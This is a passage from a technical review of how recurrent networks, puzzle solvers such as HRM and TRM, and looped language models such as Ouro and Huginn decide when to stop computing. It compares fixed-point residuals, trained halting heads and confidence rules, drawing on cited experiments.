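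A network's state can enter the region where it halts without settling. Suppose each update subtracts 1 from a single number, and the network stops once the number is below 0.5. Starting from 24, it stops after 24 updates, and the residual is 1 at every update. A rule that required a small residual would never stop this network.

In the copying task, the state cannot reach a fixed point before the end, because a network at a fixed point with no input would keep repeating the same token and never produce the end token. The margin stays negative until the last step, but the state already determines when it will turn positive.

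### States with the same number of steps left

Dräger first studied five networks, each with a single layer of 128 tanh units. Suppose one of them has to make four copies and has finished two. In another run on the same symbols, it has to make three copies and has finished one. Both runs have two copies, or 16 symbols, left. The network's state should be the same in both runs if it carries only what remains to be done, but could be quite different if it carries the original instruction and the number of steps taken.

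On 512 new sequences, such states were close together, with an average distance 0.165 times that between states one copy apart. The match was much worse at some points in the output, where this ratio reached 0.862. After subtracting the average state for each output symbol, Dräger also predicted the number of steps left with a linear readout from just two dimensions of the state (R² was between 0.73 and 0.98).

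The state follows nearly the same path during each copy. After subtracting each copy's average state, Dräger found that the paths of successive copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.939, where 1 means the same direction. Shifting one path by a single symbol reduced this to −0.138. The state therefore goes around a loop once per copy, and the center of the loop moves as the number of copies left falls.

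Dräger trained five more networks on one to six copies. Two learned the same arrangement, two kept substantial traces of the original instruction when many copies remained, and one failed the task.

### Removing one copy from the output

To test whether this part of the state controls stopping, Dräger fitted a transformation on 256 sequences. It takes a state at the start of a copy and estimates the state the network would have had at the same step if the instruction had asked for one fewer copy. Dräger applied it once to each new sequence and let the unchanged network continue. The network produced the whole shortened output correctly, including the end token, in 94.4% of cases.

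| Change to the state | Stops at the intended step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted transformation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average change, the same for every sequence | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Transformation fitted to shuffled target states | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Average target state in place of the actual state | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

Part of this result follows from the setup. The state determines the rest of the output, so moving it exactly to the state of the shorter run must shorten the output. The more informative findings are that a transformation fitted on some sequences works on others, and that even adding the same average change to every sequence works 72.8% of the time. Removing a copy therefore shifts the state in much the same way whatever the network is copying.

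The last two controls break the link between the target state and the stored sequence. Symbol accuracy then falls to about the level of guessing among 16 symbols, but roughly half the runs still stop at the intended step. Some of the timing can evidently remain when the content is lost.

The experiment does not show whether the networks count copies or individual steps. Every sequence has eight symbols, so when two full copies are left, 16 steps are always left. Dräger suggests varying the sequence length to find out which they count.

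What a network tracks could greatly affect how well it handles outputs longer than those it was trained on. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on sequences of brackets, with or without an end token, and tested them on sequences about ten times as long. Networks trained with the end token scored 0.60 to 0.68 at closing brackets correctly, while those trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98. Training with the end token had spread the networks' states out by position in the sequence, and this pattern broke down beyond the trained lengths.

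In a second task, translating commands into actions, the states of networks trained with an end token did settle, but only after the end token became the most likely prediction. When Newman and colleagues prevented the networks from emitting it, the states stayed where they were. Here the state settled because it had reached the stopping region, so settling could not have been the cue for stopping.

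### Timing by phase in linear networks

Dräger also trained five linear state space models, recurrent networks whose update is linear in the state. Each model's state is 64 pairs of numbers, and each update rotates every pair by its own fixed angle and rescales it. If two runs store the same symbols but have different instructions, the difference between their states rotates in the same way, and each pair contributes to the difference in the end token's margin.

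A network could use rotation to time a stop. For example, three clock hands of length 1 could all start pointing up and turn by 45, 90 and 135 degrees per step. The heights of their tips above the centre would add up to 0 or −1 after each of the first seven steps, and to 3 after the eighth. A network that checked the total after each step and stopped when it exceeded 2 would stop at step eight, although the hands never slow down. Starting each hand one step further forward would make the stop one step earlier, so the starting angles can encode the stopping time.

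In the trained models, the contributions mostly cancel during copying and line up near the intended stop. When Dräger rotated each pair's difference by its own random angle, the models still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly but stopped at the right step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of runs. Rotating all the pairs by the same random angle kept them aligned with one another, and 27% to 32% of runs stopped correctly. Stopping correctly therefore depends on the relative angles, but they are not enough on their own. In the clock example, turning every hand by another 180 degrees would keep them aligned but make the total −3 at step eight.

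Because these models are linear, Dräger could also set the number of copies by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the state. When the original instruction was for three copies, adding the vector produced one, two, four or five copies instead, with the whole output correct in 91% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. Four copies worked every time, although Dräger had not used that target to fit the vector. The vector failed at six copies. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

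Neuroscientists have proposed a similar mechanism for how brains time intervals. *In Search of Oscillatory Traces of the Internal Clock* describes the striatal beat frequency model, in which neurons deep in the brain detect particular combinations of phases among many cortical oscillators. The review finds little evidence so far for a dedicated set of such oscillators.

### A halting unit that fires before the answer

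Noon (2026), *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models*, studies small state space models, with about five million parameters and a separate halting unit, on artificial problems. The main task is a parity problem like the one Graves used, in which the network reads two to eight bits and writes out each step before the answer. Training can add a fixed penalty per token, a term that trains the halting unit to signal when the network has enough information to answer, or both.

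In the networks with the strongest effect, the halting unit's output rose as the entropy of the recurrent state fell, with an average correlation of −0.836. The output rose about two tokens before the entropy fell. Noon interprets this as the network anticipating the end of its own computation, but does not explain how to calculate the entropy.

The state rarely converged. When the networks generated their own text, 96.1% of runs cycled. Noon suggests that the halting unit detects when the state enters the region around the cycle, which would be another case of stopping on entry into a region. But the paper doesn't define its cycling score. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) checked for cycles more directly in networks trained for control tasks, by measuring how far the state was from its starting point after one loop. The distance was about 0.00001.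 Noon reports no comparable measurement. The written steps also share the same format, which alone might make the state pass through similar values at each step.

A halting unit could produce the two-token lead without sensing progress, by learning a countdown or recognizing the approaching end of the text. It could learn a countdown because the number of steps depends only on the number of bits, and it could recognize the end because every solution finishes with the word "Result" and the answer. Noon attributes the transformers' halting behavior to recognizing the end of the text, since their halting units detected the right stopping point almost perfectly while the units' outputs barely correlated with entropy. The same explanation could apply to the state space models, which process the same text.

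Other comparisons also weaken Noon's interpretation:

- **No halting training.** A state space model trained only to predict tokens never detected the right stopping point, yet its halting output still correlated with state entropy at −0.759 in one of Noon's tables. Another table gives −0.290 for what appears to be the same comparison. There was no two-token lead in this model, so the lead is better evidence of an effect of training than the correlation is.
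- **A new task.** Noon tested the halting units on arithmetic without further training. The transformers did slightly better than the state space models, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 69.3% and 64.2%. After Noon trained the rest of each network on arithmetic, the state space models led by 94.5% to 86.4%. But that training could have adapted the states to suit the frozen halting units.

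### The veto and the word "proprioception"

Noon also trained a second output to detect cycling and block false stops. This raised accuracy from 51.7% to 73.6%, which suggests that the halting unit had been ending many runs too early. It is less clear whether the second output could distinguish false stops from good ones. Its cycling signals were correct 96.2% of the time, but 96.1% of runs cycled. If the test had the same share of cycling runs, signaling cycling every time would have given an F1 score of 98.0%, slightly above the trained output's 97.0%.

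The accuracy figures raise the same doubt. Noon reports that 72.9% of cycling runs and 89.7% of converging runs gave the right answer. The average, weighted by how common each kind was, is 73.6%, which is exactly the accuracy with the veto. The improvement may come from ignoring the halting unit almost entirely. Comparing the trained veto with a rule that blocks every stop would test this. The networks got 88% to 90% of answers right when generating freely in Noon's main tests, and the paper does not explain why accuracy is so much lower here.

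In biology, proprioception depends on receptors that sense the body's state, such as limb position and muscle tension. *Functional and molecular insights into muscle proprioceptors* notes that people and animals that lose it move less well. Noon's halting unit is similar in one respect, because it reads the network's state and can end the run. But Noon did not alter the state's entropy, or the network's progress through the problem, to see whether the unit responded, so the term "proprioception" goes beyond what Noon measured. One test would be to use a transformation like Dräger's to move the state one step closer to the answer and see whether the unit fires correspondingly earlier.

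### Which variable the signal follows

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) shows that a correlation can mislead. The networks read up to 20 tokens and had to produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. In one network, the activity of two neurons closely followed the count. But when the researchers copied both neurons' activity from one run into another, the network produced the output expected from the new count only 39.9% of the time.

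Interventions on larger parts of the state worked much better, but they did not always identify a single variable. A network could solve this task with one count that goes up and then down to zero, or with two counts that it compares. Grant and colleagues searched for directions in the state that matched each method, then swapped the activity along those directions between runs. In networks that used the same token for reading and responding, directions at right angles to one another matched neither method well. When the researchers allowed other angles, both methods predicted the effects of the swaps with over 95% accuracy. This is possible because the single count is the difference between the other two. An intervention can therefore show that a network's stopping depends on some count without showing which counts the network keeps.

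Large language models also carry information about when they will stop. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the probe was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. In another model, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", as it does when it reconsiders. The model's state may have reflected the extra work ahead, or the probe may just respond to that word.

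Merzouk and colleagues then pushed Llama's state along the probe's direction while it was writing. Depending on the strength and sign of the push, the average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without a push. They acknowledge this doesn't show that the model uses the estimate when its state isn't pushed. Unlike Dräger, they did not try random directions, so pushes of the same size in other directions might also change the length.

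## Puzzle solvers that settle on wrong answers

Unlike ACT and PonderNet, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trains its halting unit, or halting head, to predict whether the current answer is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues designed HRM for Sudokus, mazes and abstract grid puzzles (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than most language models have. After training on 1,000 hard puzzles and reshuffled versions of them, it solved 55.0% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection whose puzzles require a good solver program to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. In many of its failures, HRM settles on a wrong grid.

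### Segments and the fixed-point assumption

HRM has two modules, each with its own state. The low-level module updates several times while the high-level state stays the same, and then the high-level module updates once. After a few of these cycles, an output layer computes a digit for every cell from the high-level state. This whole pass is a *segment*. The next segment starts from the state the previous one reached, and HRM runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle.

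Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the network from settling too early, because updates contribute little once it has settled. In HRM, each high-level update changes the low-level module's input, which gives that module a new fixed point to approach.

Training measures the error after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. To save memory, it calculates the gradient through only the last update of each module. The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, h* = F(h*, x). Differentiating both sides with respect to the weights θ gives

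dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. The inverse equals I + J + J² + …, and HRM keeps only the first term, I.

In the one-variable update 0.5h + 1, raising the constant from 1 to 1.01 moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.02, but the one-step gradient counts only the direct change of 0.01, half the total. If the slope were 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would miss nine-tenths of the change. The approximation is therefore poor for a state that settles slowly, even if it reaches a fixed point.

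In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out that HRM probably isn't at a fixed point when it uses this approximation. It makes only four updates beforehand, and the residuals stayed clearly above zero even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one two-layer network and calculates the gradient through a full round of seven updates. Using the full-round gradient raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the updates with a procedure that searches for a true fixed point slowed training and worsened the results, so a network can evidently learn to solve these puzzles without settling first.

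### A halting head trained on correct answers

After each segment, HRM's halting head reads the high-level state and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Training gives them these targets:

- **Halt:** 1 if every cell of the current answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- **Continue:** the larger of the head's own two outputs after the next segment, or just its halting output if no further segment is allowed.

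The head signals a stop when the halting output is the larger of its two outputs. Extra segments carry no penalty, so both targets approach 1 if the answer is right and will stay right, and both approach 0 if it is wrong and will stay wrong. Comparing the outputs is therefore clearly informative only when the answer is about to change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

TRM drops the second output, so training no longer needs an extra pass through the network to calculate that output's target. Its head learns only the probability that the current answer is correct, and it signals a stop when this exceeds one half. Accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for a TRM with both outputs, a difference Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant.

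Neither version trains the head to detect settling. In both models, the head mainly affects training, where a stop signal replaces the puzzle in the batch with a new one. HRM runs fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku-Extreme training puzzle, but all 16 on every test puzzle. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) added this kind of halting to the training of a similar model. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 82.2% on the training puzzles but rose from 76.5% to 84.8% on new ones. They attribute this to less overfitting on easy puzzles.

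Movahedi and colleagues compared their model with a version of TRM, whose halting unit made it less accurate on chains of permutations. On Sudokus, the unit did give harder puzzles more loops, but the team's residual rule was more accurate and used less computation.

### Losing a correct answer

If a correct answer is a fixed point, a network that has found it should keep it. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this by hiding one row or one cell of a completed Sudoku. HRM stayed at the correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. In one example, it had the correct answer after the first two segments and then replaced it with wrong answers. In another, it never found the one missing digit. HRM regenerates all 81 cells in every segment, so it can also overwrite digits that the puzzle supplies.

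This did not happen on the hard test puzzles, where later segments did not change the answer once HRM had solved the puzzle. Ren and Liu attribute the failures to the training data, which contained only hard puzzles and so gave the network little practice at staying near a solution. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. HRM then stopped failing on the nearly finished puzzles, and its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

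### Plateaus, jumps and rival attractors

The average error over all test puzzles falls smoothly from one segment to the next. The error on a single puzzle usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average is smooth because these sudden drops to zero happen at different segments for different puzzles. For example, if 16 puzzles each drop at a different segment, the average falls by a sixteenth per segment.

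Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state in two dimensions and sorted the runs into four modes.

| Mode | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Finds the solution in the first few segments | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers in one region, then leaps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point | Wrong |

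A residual rule would let a wandering run continue, but it would stop a non-trivial failure just as it would a success, because the network settles in both cases. The eight-unit memory could similarly settle in a pattern it never stored.

For one puzzle that HRM solved after a long plateau, Ren and Liu started the state at many points around both the misleading region and the solution. Each attracted the states closest to it, and a clear boundary separated the two. HRM solved the puzzle in only one or two segments when it started on the solution's side of the boundary, but when it started on the other side it was stuck for a varying number of segments, sometimes permanently.

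Ren and Liu call both points fixed points, but HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a state exactly at a fixed point could never leave. If a run escapes, its state must have been drifting slowly near one, so some non-trivial failures might become successes if the network ran for longer.

To see why the network might settle on a wrong grid, Ren and Liu counted rule violations. Their score is the total number of surplus copies of digits across all rows, columns and boxes, so a legal grid scores 0. Suppose a grid is correct except that two digits in the same row and box are swapped. The row and box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns has a duplicate, so the score is 2. Correcting only one of the cells leaves a duplicate in the row, the box and one column, which raises the score to 3. Correcting the other cell as well lowers it to 0. A process that changed one cell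 at a time and accepted only changes that lowered the score would never make this correction.

The misleading attractor appeared to be a shallow minimum of this kind. Along the straight line from the attractor to the solution, the score rose slightly before falling to 0. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimizes the score.

They do conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, since most segments on a plateau bring it no closer to the answer. Wang and colleagues had looked at HRM's intermediate grids and thought they resembled a search that backtracks from dead ends. A flat error curve is consistent with both views, because a search can rule out options without getting more cells right. The rival attractors are better evidence for guessing, because they show that the result can depend on where the state starts.

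### More attempts and a halting filter

If the result depends on the starting point, trying different ones should help. Disturbing the state directly usually made HRM unstable, so Ren and Liu varied the runs in two indirect ways. In *relabeling*, they made nine copies of each puzzle with the digits swapped, for example turning every 3 into a 7, and reversed the swap in the answers. In *bootstrapping*, they ran the same puzzle on ten versions of the network saved at different points late in training.

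Runs that the halting head does not stop within the limit count as failures, and their answers are discarded. The final answer is the most common one among the remaining runs. The head now affects the final answer, which it did not do when HRM always ran all 16 segments.

| Methods | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Easier training copies | 59.9% |
| Bootstrapping | 64.2% |
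| Relabeling | 73.2% |
| Easier copies and relabeling | 78.4% |
| Easier copies and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| Bootstrapping and relabeling | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Used alone, the easier copies add 4.9 points, bootstrapping adds 9.2 and relabeling adds 18.2. These gains sum to 32.3 points, but the three methods together add 41.9, so each method's contribution depends on which others are already in use. The easier copies, for example, add 11.5 points when added last. Averaged over every order of adding the methods, relabeling contributes about 18.5 points, bootstrapping 14.5 and the easier copies 9.

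Most of the improvement therefore comes from running the network more times, which takes correspondingly more compute. The head learned to predict correctness, so it makes sense to use it to reject runs stuck at a wrong answer. But every result with multiple runs uses both the filter and the vote, so we can't tell how much the filter adds.

On the Maze-Hard benchmark, bootstrapping alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%. Swapping the start and the goal, the equivalent of relabeling, raised it only to 76.7%. Misleading attractors were rarer on this benchmark, and most failures occurred because the network could not hold a stable answer.

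### Training that makes wrong states unstable

Another way to choose among several runs is to take the one with the lowest residual, meaning the one that has settled most completely. Huang and colleagues tested this on Sudokus and found that, with an ordinary TRM, it could do worse than majority voting because some runs had settled very firmly on wrong answers.

They then changed the training so that each run began from a random state instead of always the same one, and each update included a little random noise. The network had to reach the right answer from many starting states and despite small disturbances. With this training, choosing the answer with the lowest residual did about as well as voting over the same number of runs, or better. Accuracy in a single run of ordinary length rose only slightly on Sudoku, from 84.8% to 86.4%, but rose from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes. With runs four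 times as long and 128 random starts per puzzle, the model solved 99.8% of the Sudokus.

In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how training affects the residual. Their model starts with random noise in place of the solution and gradually removes the noise. At every stage it also predicts the whole solution as a set of probabilities for each cell. With *self-conditioning*, the model also receives its previous prediction as input, so it can correct its earlier answers. The residual here is the difference between successive predictions, averaged over the cells.

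Under ordinary self-conditioning, this residual distinguished right from wrong answers on Sudoku-Extreme no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). As the model made more passes, its predictions changed less and less while their error grew, so it was settling on wrong answers with increasing confidence. The model solved 32.6% of the puzzles.

The cause was a mismatch between training and use. In training, the previous prediction came from a single pass on a partly noisy copy of the true solution, but in use it came from a long series of the model's own predictions, including mistakes the model had never learned to correct.

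*Fixed-Point Forcing* removes much of this mismatch. On about half of the training steps, the model first runs its own prediction loop for up to 16 passes, then receives the result as the previous prediction and is trained to predict the true solution. The noisy copy, the target and the network's architecture stay the same. The model is therefore trained to move away from a wrong grid when the loop has drifted toward one, and to reach the solution and stay there when the loop has nearly finished.

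With this training, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 1.00 and the solve rate from 32.6% to 99.2%. Wrong answers kept changing after correct ones had settled. Because only the training input changed, this is strong evidence that the link between settling and correctness comes from training, and that the same architecture can have it or lack it. The AUROC of 1.00 calls for a little more caution, because a 99.2% solve rate leaves only about eight failures in 1,000 puzzles, so there would be few wrong final answers to rank. Helbling and colleagues also say that convergence does not formally guarantee a correct answer.

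Wrong fixed points also depend on how hard the task is. On a set of easier Sudokus, ordinary self-conditioning alone raised the solve rate from about 30% to 99%.

### One fixed point from every starting state

A network with only one fixed point per puzzle could not have rival attractors. According to Movahedi and colleagues, their solver has only one if every update brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. All starting states then converge to the same point. But they note that a network that pulls states together too strongly can compute much less, and they do not force their solver to meet the condition.

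Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, adapted this solver so that the state of each cell is a vector of length 1, which can change direction but not size. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Rotate each cell's vector a fraction λ of the way toward the vector for its input, such as a given digit or a blank.
2. Apply the network to get a proposed new state.
3. Stop if the proposal is within about 8 degrees of the old state for every cell. Otherwise, rotate the old state toward the proposal and repeat.

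The angle in the third step is the residual, so the solver needs no halting head. On the 149 test puzzles of Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, the version using the residual rule solved 59.1% and a version with a trained halting head solved 54.4%, a difference of seven puzzles.

They prove that if λ is above a threshold that depends on the network and the puzzle, there is a single fixed point. Full updates lead to it from every starting state except those in which some cell's vector points exactly away from its input. The proof also requires that the network be smooth near the input and not turn any cell's input vector into its exact opposite.

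The proof works because the first step shrinks the angle between each vector and its input to 1 − λ of its previous size. This squeezes all the states into a small region. If the network stretches distances in that region by at most a factor L, a full iteration multiplies the distance between two states by at most (1 − λ)L. With λ = 0.9 and L = 4, for example, the distance shrinks to at most 0.4 of what it was.

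Zela and colleagues checked this on 32 Sudokus by starting a trained network from eight different states. At λ = 0.47, the value found in training, all eight runs ended in the same state on 72% of the puzzles. Above 0.8, they did so on every puzzle. But once λ was above about 0.7, the state they reached no longer solved the puzzle. This makes sense because with λ at 1, every iteration would start from the input alone, so the network would repeat the same pass and settle immediately, without refining its answer.

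On one maze, all eight runs with a λ of 0.7 reached the same state, which did solve the maze. So a unique fixed point can be right or wrong. Because the theorem guarantees that different runs will agree, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Settling as evidence of a right answer

Zela and colleagues also ran their own solver and the one by Movahedi and colleagues on 1,000 Sudokus and 1,000 mazes, for up to 1,000 iterations each. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

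| Solver and task | Halted, right | Halted, wrong | Never halted, right | Never halted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zela and colleagues, Sudoku | 750 | 0 | 209 | 41 |
| Movahedi and colleagues, Sudoku | 880 | 35 | 0 | 85 |
| Zela and colleagues, mazes | 872 | 120 | 6 | 2 |
| Movahedi and colleagues, mazes | 832 | 127 | 28 | 13 |

On Sudokus, the first solver was right every time it halted, but it was also right on most of the puzzles where it never halted. The second solver halted on some wrong answers, and it was wrong every time it failed to halt.

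On mazes, halting is almost no evidence that an answer is right. The first solver halted on 99.3% of the mazes it got right and 98.4% of those it got wrong. Some of these errors may be correct answers, since a maze in this benchmark can have several equally short paths and the scoring accepts only one. Huang and colleagues made a version of the benchmark without this ambiguity, and repeating the comparison on it would show how well halting separates right answers from wrong ones when each maze has only one correct answer.

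A long settling time is even weaker evidence, because it depends on how the solver updates its state. Zela and colleagues replaced the usual steps with Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to cancel out oscillations. On the same Sudoku network, the median number of iterations before halting fell from 435 to 37, while accuracy hardly changed (95.9% and 95.3%). The solver now halted on 95.4% of the puzzles, and 99.9% of those answers were right. Many of the puzzles on which it had never halted therefore had a stable solution that the usual steps were too slow to reach.

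Settling is good evidence of a right answer only if correct states are stable and wrong ones are unstable. Ren and Liu's easier training copies helped make correct states stable, but they left enough misleading attractors for repeated runs to add another 37 points. A strong pull toward the input ensures that the state settles but does nothing to make the result correct. Fixed-Point Forcing comes closest to meeting both requirements because it trains the model on the states that the model's own loop produces.

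Even then, the evidence is reliable only to the extent that the new puzzles resemble the training puzzles. Testing HRM only on hard Sudokus would suggest that it never abandons a correct answer, but it does so on a quarter of the nearly finished ones.

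## Exit gates in looped language models

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each token it writes, which adds computation but no weights. It therefore has to stop looping many times in a single text, whereas a puzzle solver such as HRM stops once and returns one grid. After the last loop for a token, an output layer turns the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

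Ouro and Huginn are two of the best-studied looped models. Ouro uses a trained halting unit, called its exit gate, to determine when to stop, while Huginn uses an untrained rule that compares successive predictions. Researchers have tested both kinds of signal against simple measures of confidence, and which works best depends on the model, the task and the method of choosing a threshold.

### Ouro's gate and Huginn's rule

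Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller model runs the text through 24 layers up to four times. The text enters only once, as the starting state, so each later loop receives only the state that the previous loop produced. After each loop, the gate applies one linear layer and a sigmoid to the state. The gate's outputs determine pₜ, the overall probability of stopping at loop t, as in PonderNet, except that the fourth loop gets the remaining probability.

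The model stops at the first loop where the running total p₁ + … + pₜ reaches a threshold q. The halting outputs used earlier to compare ACT and PonderNet (0.1, 0.3 and 0.7) give running totals of 0.1, 0.37 and 0.81. The model would stop at the third loop with q = 0.5 and at the second with q = 0.3. With Ouro's default of q = 1, the model never stops early.

Popescu and colleagues describe how Ouro's designers trained the gate in two stages. In the first, the gate and the rest of the model learn together from the loss

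loss = Σ pₜLₜ − β H(p)

where Lₜ is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution. This is PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior instead of a geometric one. The difference matters because a uniform prior, unlike a geometric one, adds no charge for each expected update. At this stage the gate has no reason to prefer an early loop unless the early prediction is as good as the later ones.

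In the second stage, the designers froze the model and trained only the gate. They measured how much each loop reduced the prediction error compared with the previous loop, counting any increase as zero, and converted this improvement into a target between "exit" and "continue". The gate therefore estimates whether another loop would improve the prediction of the next token, much like the halting head in *RecurTrace*. Neither stage trains it to detect that the state has stopped changing.

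Huginn starts from a random state and receives the text again at every loop. Its exit rule measures settling in the predictions rather than in the state. After each loop, the rule calculates the KL divergence between the new prediction and the previous one, and the model stops processing the token once the divergence is below 0.0005. If there are only two possible next words and a loop raises the probability of one from 70% to 72%, the divergence is about 0.001 and the model continues. A rise from 70% to 71% gives a divergence of about 0.00024, so the model stops. The rule needs no training, but it requires a full prediction after every loop, whereas the gate needs only a weighted sum of the state's components.

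The surrounding software determines what Ouro's gate can change. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, the released code runs all four loops for every token regardless of the gate. If a user sets a threshold, the code uses it to choose which loop's state goes to the output layer. The gate can then affect the next word, but it saves no computation. The gate's output doesn't enter the loop, because each new state depends only on the previous one.

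### How a gate shapes the states it reads

During joint training, the gate also affects the states it reads. As in PonderNet, loops with a low stopping probability receive little training. Popescu and colleagues point out that this makes a poor gate hard to diagnose, because it may be misreading good states or its own training may have made the states worse.

The researchers separated the two possibilities in small networks that did arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression and up to six loops. Some networks had trained gates. For the others, which had no gate, the researchers fixed the weight of each loop's error in advance. The weights were either equal or declining, with 30% on the first loop, 21% on the second, about 15% on the third, and so on, and the remainder on the last. The researchers afterward gave the networks without gates a confidence rule, which stopped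 the network when its best answer outscored the runner-up by a set margin.

The table gives the average number of loops that each kind of network needed to reach 95% accuracy, over three training runs.

| Loss weights, or prior for the gate | No gate, confidence rule | Linear gate | Two-layer gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.19 | 4.49 | 4.30 |
| Declining | 1.38 | 2.80 | 3.58 |

The comparison favored the gates, because the researchers picked the best penalty strength for each kind of gate but used the same confidence rule throughout. With declining weights, the networks without gates reached 99% accuracy in 1.55 loops, and no network with a gate reached 98%.

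To find out whether the gates or the networks' states were at fault, the researchers froze the networks and trained new gates on them. New gates stopped early and lost little accuracy when they used the states of a network trained without a gate, but a new gate did no better than the original on a network trained with one. A linear layer can evidently detect a good stopping signal when the states contain one, so the problem was mainly in the states. One network trained with a gate got only 76.1% of answers right even after all six loops, compared with 100% for a network trained without one.

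The movement of the hidden state was a poor stopping signal in these networks. A rule based on it ran for 5.80 of the six loops in a network where a confidence rule needed 1.26. The movement-based rule's calculations also took enough time to make it slower than running all six loops.

### Gates and simple rules in Ouro

The gate and the untrained rules are more closely matched in the released Ouro models. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best of several untrained rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks for each of the two model sizes, choosing the thresholds on separate questions. Of the twelve comparisons, the untrained rule was more accurate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three.

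In the same results, the gate was more accurate than the untrained rule with fewer loops in two comparisons, and equally accurate with fewer loops in a third. Overall the two methods were nearly even, though the untrained method had the advantage of several rules to choose from. Most of the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point.

In eight of the twelve comparisons in Ouro, the best untrained rule measured how far the hidden state had moved or turned since the previous loop. The same signal had been nearly useless in the arithmetic networks, so results from one looped model are a weak guide to which signal will work in another.

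### How the choice of threshold changes the winner

A stopping signal needs a threshold before it can save computation. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Mahesh Reddy Pagadala shows that how the threshold is chosen can determine which signal looks better. The experiments used the smaller Ouro model, with one stopping decision per multiple-choice question. They compared Ouro's gate with a probe that Pagadala trained to predict whether the current answer would stay the same through the fourth loop.

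Pagadala chose the thresholds by two rules. The lenient rule took the threshold that saved the most loops while lowering accuracy on development questions by at most one percentage point. The strict rule also required the upper limit of a bootstrap estimate of that drop to be one point or less. The bootstrap redraws the questions at random thousands of times to estimate how large the drop might plausibly be. The table shows how much of the four-loop budget each signal then saved on 4,750 new questions, averaged over three benchmarks.

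| Rule for choosing the threshold | Saved by the gate | Saved by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35.9% | 33.7% |
| Strict | 18.6% | 23.9% |

The gate saved more computation under the lenient rule and the probe saved more under the strict one, but accuracy fell in both cases. On the new questions, the lenient thresholds lowered accuracy by more than one point in five of the six combinations of signal and benchmark. Under the strict rule, the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate 0.08, so the probe achieved part of its larger saving by giving up accuracy.

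Part of the explanation may be that the strict rule penalizes every answer that early stopping changes, even when the changes cancel out. Suppose stopping early on 1,000 questions turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The net loss is zero, but the two numbers might well differ in another sample, so the upper bound on the loss is about 1.04 points, just over the allowed limit. If only two answers change each way, the upper bound is about 0.33 points. When Pagadala adjusted both signals to save 20% of the loops on development questions, the gate changed the correctness of 3.3 answers per hundred and the probe changed that of 1.3.

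This can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained rule changed more answers than the gate did and still saved more under the strict rule. Like Huginn's rule, the untrained rule compares successive predictions by KL divergence, but it does so over the answer options and uses a separate threshold for each benchmark. It saved 23.8% of the budget, which differs from the trained probe's saving by about 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

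Training the probe therefore brought no demonstrated gain, even though its inputs included the gate's output. The two signals may still not be equally good, since in earlier held-out tests on the development data the probe saved 25.8% and the divergence rule 20.7%.

The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a benchmark not used to train the probe or choose the thresholds, it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. The gate kept its accuracy there but saved only 2.8% of the budget.

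### Early answers and late gates

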